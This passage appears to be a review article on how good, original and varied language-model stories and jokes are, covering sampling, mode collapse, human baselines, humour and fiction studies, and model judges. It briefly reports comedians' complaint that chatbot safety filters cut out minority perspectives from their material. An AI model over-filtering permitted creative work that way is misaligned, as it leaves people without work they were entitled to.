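# Quality, originality and variety in stories and jokes written by language models

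## What it means for writing to be good, original or varied

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and creative writing is one of their main uses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot users in *Artificial Hivemind* and found that 58% asked for some kind of creative content.

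A reader may well enjoy a single story or joke written by a language model, but a hundred of them are often much more alike than a hundred by different people. Whether any of them is original, in the sense that nobody had written it before, is a separate question. Researchers have used the word "creativity" for all three qualities, and their results often seem to contradict one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, suspect that this loose use of the word is the cause. That seems plausible, because a study of how much readers enjoy a story and a study of how much fifty stories differ can reach opposite conclusions about "creativity" without contradicting each other.

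### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this step in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for". In a toy vocabulary of four words, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, so "all" is the most likely next word but would be drawn less than half the time.

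The program could instead choose the most likely token every time. The same request would then always produce the same text, and Jurafsky and Martin note that such text tends to be generic and repetitive. If the program draws tokens strictly according to their probabilities, it fairly often picks an odd word that spoils the sentence, because there are so many odd words, even though each one is improbable.

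Temperature is a setting that lets the user choose how strongly a model favors its most probable words. The program divides every score by the temperature, T, before it applies softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is naming the animal in a children's story, with probabilities of 0.6 for a fox, 0.3 for an owl and 0.1 for a newt. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the power is 1/2, and the newt's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

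| Option | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Owl | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Newt | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The fox remains the most likely option at every temperature, because the setting never changes the order of the options. It also has little effect when the model's probabilities are very lopsided. If the fox had started at 0.98, with 0.015 for the owl and 0.005 for the newt, it would still turn up about 84% of the time at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature further makes unsuitable words more likely, since the same setting applies to every token in the story, including those where only one word makes sense. A short story takes hundreds of draws, and a lot of randomness can change its wording without changing the plot.

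The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to answer them, using example requests with suitable answers. In preference tuning, they use pairs of answers to the same request, in which somebody (usually a person) has marked the better one, and adjust the model to produce answers of the preferred kind. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and it affects variety as well as how the model responds to requests. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, applied a measure of diversity to successive versions of the open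 model OLMo-2-7B and found that it fell at every stage from the base model onward.

### Three properties and some hard cases

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the definition of creativity that psychologists call standard requires a product to be both new and valuable. Newness is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be new. As Kant remarked, "there can be original nonsense". Some philosophers reject the value requirement. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that a thing can be creative without being good in any way, as long as it is new and was produced in the right way.

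That definition applies to one product at a time, so it doesn't cover whether fifty products resemble each other. For that reason *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, splits the "new" half of the definition into novelty and diversity, with quality as the third criterion. "Originality" is a better name for novelty here, since other researchers use "novelty" to mean diversity.

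Quality is how good or funny readers, audiences or experts judge a single text to be. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 model answers to open-ended requests, and the ratings for many answers varied widely. A quality score is an average of these differing judgments, and the average from novelists may differ from the average from casual readers.

Originality is how far a single text departs from what has already been written. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. A person's idea only has to be new to them to count as creative, so Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz developed it first. It is hard to say what "new to its creator" would mean for a language model, whose training data includes much of the public web, but researchers can test whether a text is new in history by comparing it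 with existing writing.

Diversity is how much the texts in a collection differ from one another. This depends on what counts as a difference, since two stories can share a plot without sharing a sentence. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two texts as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this test, a story retold with the characters renamed does not count as different.

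If ten stories share a plot and readers give each one 8 out of 10, their average quality is 8, but by the test just described the collection holds only one story. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that lowers the score for such repetition. It assumes that a reader has an 80% chance of asking for another text after each one, and it gives repeats no value. The first of ten texts carries about 22% of the total weight, so the ten retellings together score about 1.8, while ten different stories of the same quality would score 8. The example leaves originality open, because the shared plot could be Cinderella or one that nobody has told before.

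A string of random words is almost certainly original, and a hundred such strings would differ enormously from each other, but nobody would want to read them. Hou and colleagues use this case to argue that a measure of creativity must include quality. Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per request from each of twenty models, mostly from 2024, for requests that ranged from riddles to car recommendations. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B gave an average of 7.74 distinct answers out of ten, the most of any model, against 3.88 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o still scored higher on the combined measure of distinctness and quality, 3.27 to 2.81, because its answers were better.

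A new joke that nobody laughs at is original but bad. Hills and Bird could still call it creative, but it isn't creative under the standard definition. An old joke told well is good but not original, and a comedian who performs a hundred old jokes from a hundred different sources has a varied set with nothing original in it.

These cases show that writing can, in principle, have one of these properties without the others. Measured results also show this. Across 17 models from families including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, Hou and colleagues found that originality scores often had weak or even negative correlations with the other scores. This is probably partly because their tasks include coding and mathematics, where "original" means something different than it does in a story.

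Human ratings of diversity may partly reflect quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories for quality and, separately, for diversity. The experiment covered 30 prompts and three training methods. Stories from one method, DDPO, averaged 1.79 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for diversity. Compared with the other methods, DDPO did worse on the human diversity ratings than on an automatic measure of diversity. The paper suggests that people are reluctant to call a set of stories varied when the stories are poor.

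### One model repeating itself, many models agreeing

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to keep returning its most likely kind of answer when many others would do. The term comes from statistics, where the mode is the most common value. Zhang and colleagues print five answers GPT-4o gave when asked to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. Three are "Silvermist" or "Silver Mist", and the others are "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". Each name is fine, but the five are very similar. The model was sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unaltered, so the similarity came from those probabilities rather than from a low temperature.

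Within-model repetition is similarity among one model's answers to the same request, and cross-model overlap is similarity among different models' answers to it. Jiang and colleagues measured both by giving 100 requests to 25 models and collecting 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and computed how similar each pair was, with 1 as the closest possible match. Within a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

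A model can repeat itself without overlapping with other models, and the reverse is also possible. If ten models each used only one plot, and all ten plots were different, a bored user could get a new plot by switching models. If every model instead drew on the same forty plots, no single model would seem repetitive, but switching would bring nothing new. Someone who asks for one bedtime story will notice neither problem, but a magazine editor whose contributors use several different models could encounter both.

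### Why people have to answer too

People repeat each other too. Most English speakers asked to complete "as busy as a" would give the same word, and nobody would conclude that they lack imagination. The example comes from *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the study by Jiang and colleagues. In its test, 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The river is among the oldest and most common human images of time, going back to Heraclitus. The models may therefore be reproducing a narrowness that people already have, or they may be narrower than people. Telling which requires a human baseline, meaning the answers a group of people give to the same request.

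Jiang and colleagues had no human baseline. They used pairs of answers to unrelated requests for comparison, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but they concede in a later revision of their paper that this is a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a harder comparison, using pairs of model answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same question therefore explains a good part of the measured similarity, but leaves a good part unexplained. How similar people's answers would be is still unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowd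 workers, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Better baselines exist, though each has limits. Eight of the *NOVELTYBENCH* researchers answered 100 of its requests themselves. They named the filly Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, two of the eight chose Maryam Mirzakhani, whom GPT-4o named in four of its five printed answers. All eight worked or studied at one university, so a broader group would probably have varied more. For whole stories, Thennal D K and Hatzel used a Reddit forum where amateurs write fiction from shared prompts. They paired only stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither author was likely to have influenced the other.

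How varied a model's writing seems also depends on whether it is compared with one person or many. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car to buy will keep naming the same car, while a crowd will name many. A model that always recommends the same car resembles a consistent person but represents a population poorly. A group is usually the fairer comparison for fiction and jokes, because one model writes for millions of people who would otherwise have gone to different authors. The human and model collections should also be the same size. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of work on the diversity of model output, cites a finding that each additional essay adds less variety than the one before, and that the decline is faster for essays by models than for essays by people.

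## How funny audiences and comedians find model-written jokes

Whether a model's jokes are funnier than people's depends a great deal on which people and which of their jokes. Models have often beaten volunteers who have to be funny on request, which is a fairly easy standard. In a few small tests, audiences liked model jokes about as much as the work of professional comedy writers. Models tested against a harder standard, the best jokes from a large group of people, have fallen short.

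### Ordinary people

In 2024 the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz of the University of Southern California compared jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 with jokes by 105 volunteers. According to the university's account, *Think you're funny?* (Gersema, 2024), each volunteer wrote nine jokes: three new meanings for common acronyms, three completions of phrases such as "A lesser known room in the White House", and three roasts, or comic insults. ChatGPT wrote 20 answers to each of the nine prompts. A separate group then rated the jokes without knowing who had written them. Nearly 70% of the raters found ChatGPT's jokes funnier overall, a little over 25% favored the volunteers' jokes, and about 5% had no preference.

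The 70% is the share of raters who found ChatGPT funnier, whether slightly or by a lot, so it doesn't show how large the gap was. The volunteers also answered every prompt, whether or not they had a good idea for it.

Results for GPT-4o, a later model, are mixed. Axios' *AI asks* (2025) cites a study in which it beat people at text-based humor but not at image-based humor. Wu, Weber and Müller (2025), in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, found that it could do well with images too. They asked 98 people to caption popular meme pictures with jokes about work, food or sports, and let some use GPT-4o as an assistant. GPT-4o also wrote captions on its own. A second group of 98 people rated a sample of 150 memes from each source. The memes GPT-4o made alone were rated funniest on average, and those people made with its help were rated no funnier than those people made unaided.

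Most of GPT-4o's advantage came from the memes about work. The differences in funniness were not statistically significant for memes about food and sports. The pictures were well-known templates, each associated with a familiar kind of joke, which may have made the task easier than captioning a new image.

### Professional comedy writers

Gorenz and Schwarz ran a second experiment with headlines from *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 some of the headlines (50, according to Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025)) and asked for new ones in the same style. Two hundred people found the new headlines just as funny as the originals. Jens Lemmens and three co-authors describe a similar test in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*, edited by Miller, Amir and colleagues (2026). Their blind survey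 mixed snippets of professionals' material from Comedy Central's celebrity roasts with imitations by GPT-4o. Participants' ratings of the two did not differ significantly, and they were poor at guessing which was which.

Comedians write roast jokes for a particular voice and for a room where the target is sitting a few feet away. Reading the jokes in a survey therefore probably weakens the human-written ones more than the model's imitations.

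Toplyn and Amir (2025), in *Can AI Make Us Laugh?*, tested jokes from Witscript on live audiences. Witscript is a program that uses a GPT model to carry out joke-writing rules devised by Joe Toplyn, a professional comedy writer. Toplyn chose eight news topics. He used Witscript to produce jokes about them, and an experienced writer for a late-night television show wrote jokes on the same topics. Each had three days and submitted their best joke per topic. The stand-up comic Mike Perkins then performed two sets in North Hollywood, to audiences of 35 and 15, without knowing where any joke came from. Each set had four jokes from the human writer and four from Witscript. For each topic, one audience heard the human writer's joke and the other heard Witscript's.

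The researchers measured laughter in the recordings by plotting its loudness over time and taking the area under the curve, so a long laugh scores higher than a short one of the same volume. In the larger set, Witscript's jokes averaged 106 and the human's 104, and a Witscript joke got the biggest laugh of the night (241). In the smaller set, the human's jokes averaged 99 and Witscript's 66. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with four jokes on each side, only a very large difference would have been. Toplyn and Amir acknowledge this and make the much weaker claim that some of the AI jokes did better than some of the professional's. That claim is well supported, but it doesn't establish which of the two is funnier on average. Toplyn's own expertise also went into the program, the topics and the choice of jokes.

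Comedians who write with ordinary chatbots have been less impressed. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Piotr Mirowski and colleagues had 20 professional comedians spend about 45 minutes each trying to write usable material with a model. In the first of four workshops, the comedians used ChatGPT-3.5. In the others, they chose between that, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. Most felt the models failed as a writing aid because the material was bland and full of stock comic tropes. They also objected that the safety filters tended to cut out minority groups and their points of view, which are the main subject of some performers' acts, and called this a form of censorship.

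This verdict is compatible with the audience results, because a headline or one-liner only has to amuse a stranger once, while a comedian needs material that suits their voice and that they would be willing to perform. The comedians also used early models and prompted them by hand, and the researchers note that more elaborate prompting could have given better results.

Professionals disagree sharply, too. In *JEST* (Toplyn and Amir, 2026), seven television joke writers rated 80 short AI-written texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). Most of the texts were Witscript jokes, and the rest were deliberately unfunny remarks by GPT-5.1. The strictest writer's average rating was 0.35, and the most generous writer's was 1.74. The final benchmark uses ratings from only three of the seven writers, all among the more generous. All three gave the top rating to this reply to the news that couples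 who laugh together stay together: "Unless the laughter is because one of them just fell off the roof."

### The best human jokes

People working without AI did not have the highest average in the meme experiment by Wu and colleagues, but they made most of the four funniest memes. Four memes are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense if people's jokes vary more in quality than a model's. Suppose people's jokes average 4 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, while a model's average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a bell curve, about one human joke in 44 would score at least 8, compared with about one model joke in 740. In that case, the model would be the better choice for someone who needs one passable caption, while an editor choosing from a thousand submissions would do better with people.

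A larger test used *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which a host sets a topic and players compete to give the funniest reply. For *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues took 200 topics from two websites where people play the game and vote on each other's replies. For each topic, they picked the replies with the most votes, an average number and the fewest, and had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write one reply each. Four native Japanese speakers then rated each reply from 0 to 4 for overall funniness and five other qualities, including "empathy", which meant how relatable the reply was.

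| Reply | Funniness | Novelty | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.32 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.28 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.14 | 1.51 |
| Top human reply to a different topic | 0.68 | 2.38 | 0.73 |

Gemini came close to the middling human replies, but all three models were far behind the winners. On novelty, the models nearly matched the middling replies. Apart from funniness, they trailed the winners most on empathy. For one topic, players had to tear up a coupon and say one line. Raters gave the winning reply, "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'", 2 for funniness and 3 for empathy. GPT-4.1's reply, which asked whether the coupon now had zero calories, got 0.75 for funniness and 1.25 for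 empathy.

The comparison favors the human winners, however. Every topic had at least 10 human replies, or at least 100 on one of the two sites, and the researchers favored topics whose winning replies were especially popular. Each model had only one attempt. A single attempt by a model was worse than the winner of a crowded contest, but so is a single attempt by most people. The result doesn't show how well a model would do if it wrote 100 replies and somebody picked the best.

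In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) conclude that current language models produce plenty of plausible jokes, and that the main difficulty is knowing which ones people will find funny. They entered MWAHAHA, a contest for joke-writing programs in which each joke had to fit a news headline or include given words. Their program collected 50 candidate jokes per task from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, removed near-duplicates, and used a second program to predict which one people would find funniest. It came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. According to the organizers, internet volunteers and paid annotators judged the entries by comparing two programs' jokes at a time and choosing the funnier. All the entrants were programs, so the results don't show how the jokes would compare with the best human ones.

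The newest models in these comparisons with human jokes date from spring 2025. Later models may well have closed some of the gap.

### Models as judges of jokes

Human ratings of jokes are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. This works poorly when the model is simply asked what is funny. Sakabe and colleagues gave their three models the same rating task as the human raters. The correlation between human and model scores for funniness was 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the humans ranked the replies in the same order, and 0 would mean that their scores were unrelated.

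As a control, the researchers paired winning replies with unrelated topics. People gave these mismatched replies 0.68 out of 4, while Gemini gave them 3.29. GPT-4.1 scored the three models' replies between 2.79 and 2.95, higher than the 2.64 it gave the winning human replies. People had rated every model below the average player. Researchers who relied on GPT-4.1 as the judge would have concluded that models are better at *oogiri* than the best humans.

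Tikhonov and Ivanov found something similar with pairs of jokes. When they simply asked a model which of two jokes was better, its answer matched the human choice in 32% to 41% of cases, depending on the dataset, which is below the 50% expected by chance. They got much better results by having a model compare the jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor, and then fitting a small statistical formula to human choices to learn which features people liked. This predicted 64% to 83% of choices. But a formula fitted to votes on Reddit jokes got only 51% and 52% on the other two datasets, so it largely reflected the taste of Reddit users. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues also used a modest amount of human judgment to bring models to expert level at ranking captions for *New Yorker* cartoons.

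Another comparison of human and model taste uses *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete the sentence on a black card with the funniest white card they can find. In an online version, a player sees ten white cards and picks one. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) 4,947 rounds that people had played for fun, showing each round twice with the white cards in a different order. The models picked the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% expected from random choice. Any two models picked the same card as each other 21% to 45% of the time.

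A model that matches a player's pick in 18% of rounds might be doing about as well as another person would, so this result doesn't show that models have a sense of humor unlike people's. Each round records only one player's choice, so nobody knows how often two people would agree when given the same ten cards. They may agree rarely, because a program trained on players' past choices predicted new ones only 20% of the time.

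The models' agreement with each other is hard to explain as skill at spotting popular cards, because every model matched the players' choices less often than a crude rule that picks the most popular card, which scored 19%. Four of the five models chose cards about bodies and bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people, and all five picked political cards about half as often as people did. Some choices depended on a card's position in the list rather than on humor. DeepSeek favored the third card and Grok the last. But Fettach and colleagues measured agreement between models across differently shuffled lists, so a shared preference for one position could not have produced it.

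Model judges look better in *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), a tournament in which nine models wrote jokes for 700 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B judged the jokes in pairs and had to analyze each joke's comic mechanism before choosing. They produced very similar rankings, with GPT-5 first and Kimi K2 second. Llama was also a contestant and ranked itself eighth. Three people also judged 90 pairs in which both jokes were reasonably funny. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the people agreed with each other at 0.42. Adding Llama to the group raised this only to 0.43, so on these pairs Llama agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. Ajayi and Mitra had first discarded other judges that favored their own company's models, preferred longer jokes or declared too many ties, and they say that no model judges humor reliably by default.

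A ranking can also be circular if the judge's preferences shaped one of the models it ranks. HumorGen-7B, a small model that the same researchers built, came third on the broader of the tournament's two sets of prompts. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) report training it on jokes that Llama 3.3 70B had picked as the best, and Llama was also the tournament's main judge. The Qwen judge produced a similar order, which is somewhat reassuring, but a related Qwen model had helped write the training jokes. When people judged 60 pairs of jokes for the HumorGen study, the Llama judge matched their consensus on 58.3%.

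Model judges' rankings may also show differences that people's don't. In the volume edited by Miller and colleagues, Jatin Agrawal and Radhika Mamidi compared jokes written by five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. An automated judge ranked the five in exact order of size. Human annotators found no significant difference overall, but they preferred the largest model on the themes where they agreed with each other. A joke's length and which joke came first also affected the judge's choices much more than people's.

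A model judge is therefore useful for sorting many jokes or for telling a strong model from a very weak one. In the *JEST* study, a model's ratings agreed substantially with those of the professional writers, but about a quarter of the texts they rated were not meant to be jokes, which made the task easier. Only people can judge whether a model has become as funny as people. Veale (2026) points out that a good joke often divides its audience on purpose, and that a machine's sense of what is funny may differ greatly from ours.

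### Does predicting words rule out surprise?

Some researchers think that language models are inherently bad at comedy, because a joke has to surprise its audience and a model produces the most predictable words. Ajayi and Mitra open the HumorGen paper with a version of this argument, and Toplyn and Amir similarly say that models mimic patterns while jokes often break them.

Jokes need surprise, but surprise alone doesn't make them funny. The mismatched *oogiri* replies scored 2.38 for novelty, slightly more than the average player's, yet were the least funny of all. Sakabe and colleagues draw on psychologist Jerry Suls's 1972 theory that the audience first notices that something doesn't fit and then finds a way in which it does. For example, the funeral director's farewell seems out of place until the listener remembers where the customers are.

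The argument is wrong about predictable words, because words can be fairly predictable to a model and still surprise the listener. A model predicts the next words from everything before them, including the request for a joke. Something like somebody falling off a roof is very unlikely to follow a remark about happy couples in a newspaper article, but it is much more likely when the model has been asked for a punch line, because the training text contains many jokes with such turns. The audience hasn't read that text and doesn't know which turn is coming. A model also doesn't always choose its most likely word.

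HumorGen-7B is some evidence against its makers' argument that next-word prediction is an obstacle to writing funny jokes. They trained it with ordinary next-word prediction on 12,000 jokes that other models had written in the voices of six comic characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist. It won 61% of its comparisons on the broader set of prompts in *HumorRank*, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model of similar size, won 6%. Some of that gap reflects the judge's taste, but the result would be odd if next-word prediction were the obstacle. Audiences have also laughed at ChatGPT's jokes, which is more direct evidence against the argument.

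A weaker version of the argument still holds. A model that leans toward likely continuations will often produce the kind of joke that everyone has heard. An early version of ChatGPT, for example, kept repeating the same 25 jokes. In *HumorRank*, the Llama judge marked about half of Llama 3.3 70B's losing jokes as clichés. The *oogiri* winners were also more novel than the models' replies, by about 0.4 points on average. But the models' replies most lacked a situation that the audience recognized. They trailed the winners by 0.7 points on empathy, and that gap has no obvious connection with predicting words.

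## How readers and literary experts rate model-written fiction

As with jokes, ratings of a model's stories depend on who judges them and which human writers they are compared with. General readers who don't know who wrote a short story often like a model's work at least as much as a person's. Trained writers have preferred human fiction by wide margins, except in one experiment where the model had extra training on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

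### An early test against The New Yorker

In 2023 the gap between models and professional authors was very large. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) started with 12 stories from *The New Yorker*. GPT-4 summarized each plot in one sentence, and people checked the summaries. GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then each wrote a story from every summary. The models tended to write less than requested, so the researchers had them expand each draft repeatedly until it was within 200 words of the original's length. With the originals, this made 48 stories, averaging about 1,400 words.

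The researchers adapted their questions from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use to measure how creatively a person thinks. A typical task is to list unusual uses for an object. Answers earn credit for their number (fluency), range (flexibility), rarity (originality) and detail (elaboration). Eight writing experts helped turn these four criteria into 14 yes-or-no questions about a finished story, such as whether its sensory details make its world believable. Ten other experts, including professors of creative writing, literary agents, and writers with a Master of Fine Arts in the subject, then answered the questions without knowing who had written each story. Three of them assessed each one.

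| Share of "yes" answers (%) | *The New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 questions | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 |
| World-building and setting | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| Pacing | 94.4 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| Ending | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 |
| Character development | 61.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Originality in thought | 91.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 |
| Rhetorical complexity | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 |

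Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 both got their highest score on pacing and did very badly on rhetorical complexity, which is roughly whether a story has a subtext. When an ending failed, the experts' complaints included moralizing conclusions, unrealistic happy endings and unearned resolutions. When the experts ranked the four stories that shared a plot, they put the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time. They often disagreed on individual questions, but their totals for each story correlated at 0.69, so the gap doesn't come from one or two harsh judges.

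The experiment compared the models' stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*, which is about as high a standard as short fiction has. The researchers considered adding amateur stories but decided they would be too difficult and expensive to collect, so the experiment can't show how the models compared with an ordinary writer. The "originality" scores are the experts' impressions, since nobody compared the stories with existing writing.

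GPT-4 did much better against an easier standard, highly rated stories from Reddit. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared stories on qualities such as how much empathy they evoke, and GPT-4's stories did as well as the Reddit stories or better.

### General readers

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a much larger study with general readers, *Bot or not*, published in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults in the first experiment each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three written by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each participant that a person or an AI had written the story, but this was sometimes false.

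Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to the Italian newspaper Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that the highest ratings went to ChatGPT stories that readers believed a person had written. Marketplace's December radio segment, *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), covers the same study, so it isn't additional evidence.

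With so many readers, the average rating of each story is fairly precise. But the study compared only three ChatGPT stories with three human ones, and stories differ a lot in how likable they are. There are 20 ways to choose three stories from six, so even if authorship made no difference, there would be a one-in-20 chance that ChatGPT's stories took the top three places. A different choice of human stories could also have changed the result. The study is therefore strong evidence about these six stories but much weaker evidence about AI fiction in general.

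The rating experiment also can't show whether ChatGPT's stories were varied. Each participant read only one story, so they couldn't notice similarities between stories. ChatGPT's stories followed the themes of the human stories, so some of their variety came from people. And three stories would be far too few to show how varied a hundred would seem to a reader.

In a less formal test, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence invited readers to rate eight very short stories, some by well-known authors and some by AI, without knowing which were which. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* lists the human authors as Lawrence, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Robin Hobb. According to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 people took part, and three of the four highest-rated stories were AI-written, including the winner. The participants were volunteers and there were only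 eight stories, so the poll has the same weakness as the Villanova study. It does suggest that the preference isn't limited to people who rarely read fiction. But very short stories leave little room for some of a novelist's skills, such as building a long plot and developing characters over hundreds of pages.

### Guessing the author and seeing a label

In further experiments at Villanova, about 900 people tried to tell which stories were AI-written. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, Il Foglio reported. An earlier version of *Bot or not* described their performance as no better than chance. In Lawrence's poll, readers correctly identified an average of three stories out of eight, or 38%.

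If each guess was a choice between a person and an AI, random guessing would be right about half the time. Scores of 38% or 39% may mean that readers notice a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. This seems to have happened with poetry. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) cites a study by Porter and Machery in which people were more likely to think a human wrote a poem if it was by ChatGPT 3.5 than if it was by an actual poet. They also preferred the ChatGPT poems because these were more straightforward. Readers who assume that a human wrote the text they prefer will then guess wrong. With so few stories, though, one or two misleading ones could also lower everyone's score.

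At Villanova, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were better at guessing which stories were AI-written, but those who claimed knowledge of fiction were not. The experts in the *New Yorker* comparison did far better, attributing more than 80% of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to AI, although they more often took Claude 1.3's stories for an amateur's. But they had over two hours to study each set of four stories, and the models were older.

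Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story affect how much they like it. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which people gave stories poor ratings when told that an AI had written them, even if a person had. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports a study by the university's researchers in which people judged identical creative writing to be less authentic and less enjoyable if they thought AI had helped with it.

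Language models also show this bias. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton University asked 556 people and several language models which of two texts better captured a particular style. The texts were rewrites inspired by Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many ways. Haverals and Martin sometimes swapped the labels that identified the human and AI versions, and both people and models rated the same text significantly differently when its label changed (Princeton CDH, 2025).

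Readers in the Villanova study rated a story about 3% higher when they believed a person had written it. This effect was smaller than the 6% to 8% advantage that ChatGPT's stories had over those written by people.

The label effect is still a problem for blind tests, because a judge who recognizes AI writing has in effect seen the label. The experts in the *New Yorker* comparison guessed at authorship after answering the 14 questions, but many of them probably had suspicions while reading. Some of the low marks may therefore reflect a dislike of AI writing in general, but only an enormous bias could explain the whole gap between 85% and 28%.

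### Training a model on one author's books

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, found a way to make trained writers prefer a model's work. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them MFA students or graduates. Many had published in well-known literary magazines. The participants wrote passages of 200 to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Philip Roth or Virginia Woolf. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain, based on a real passage by the author that they did not see. They could choose whom to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage.

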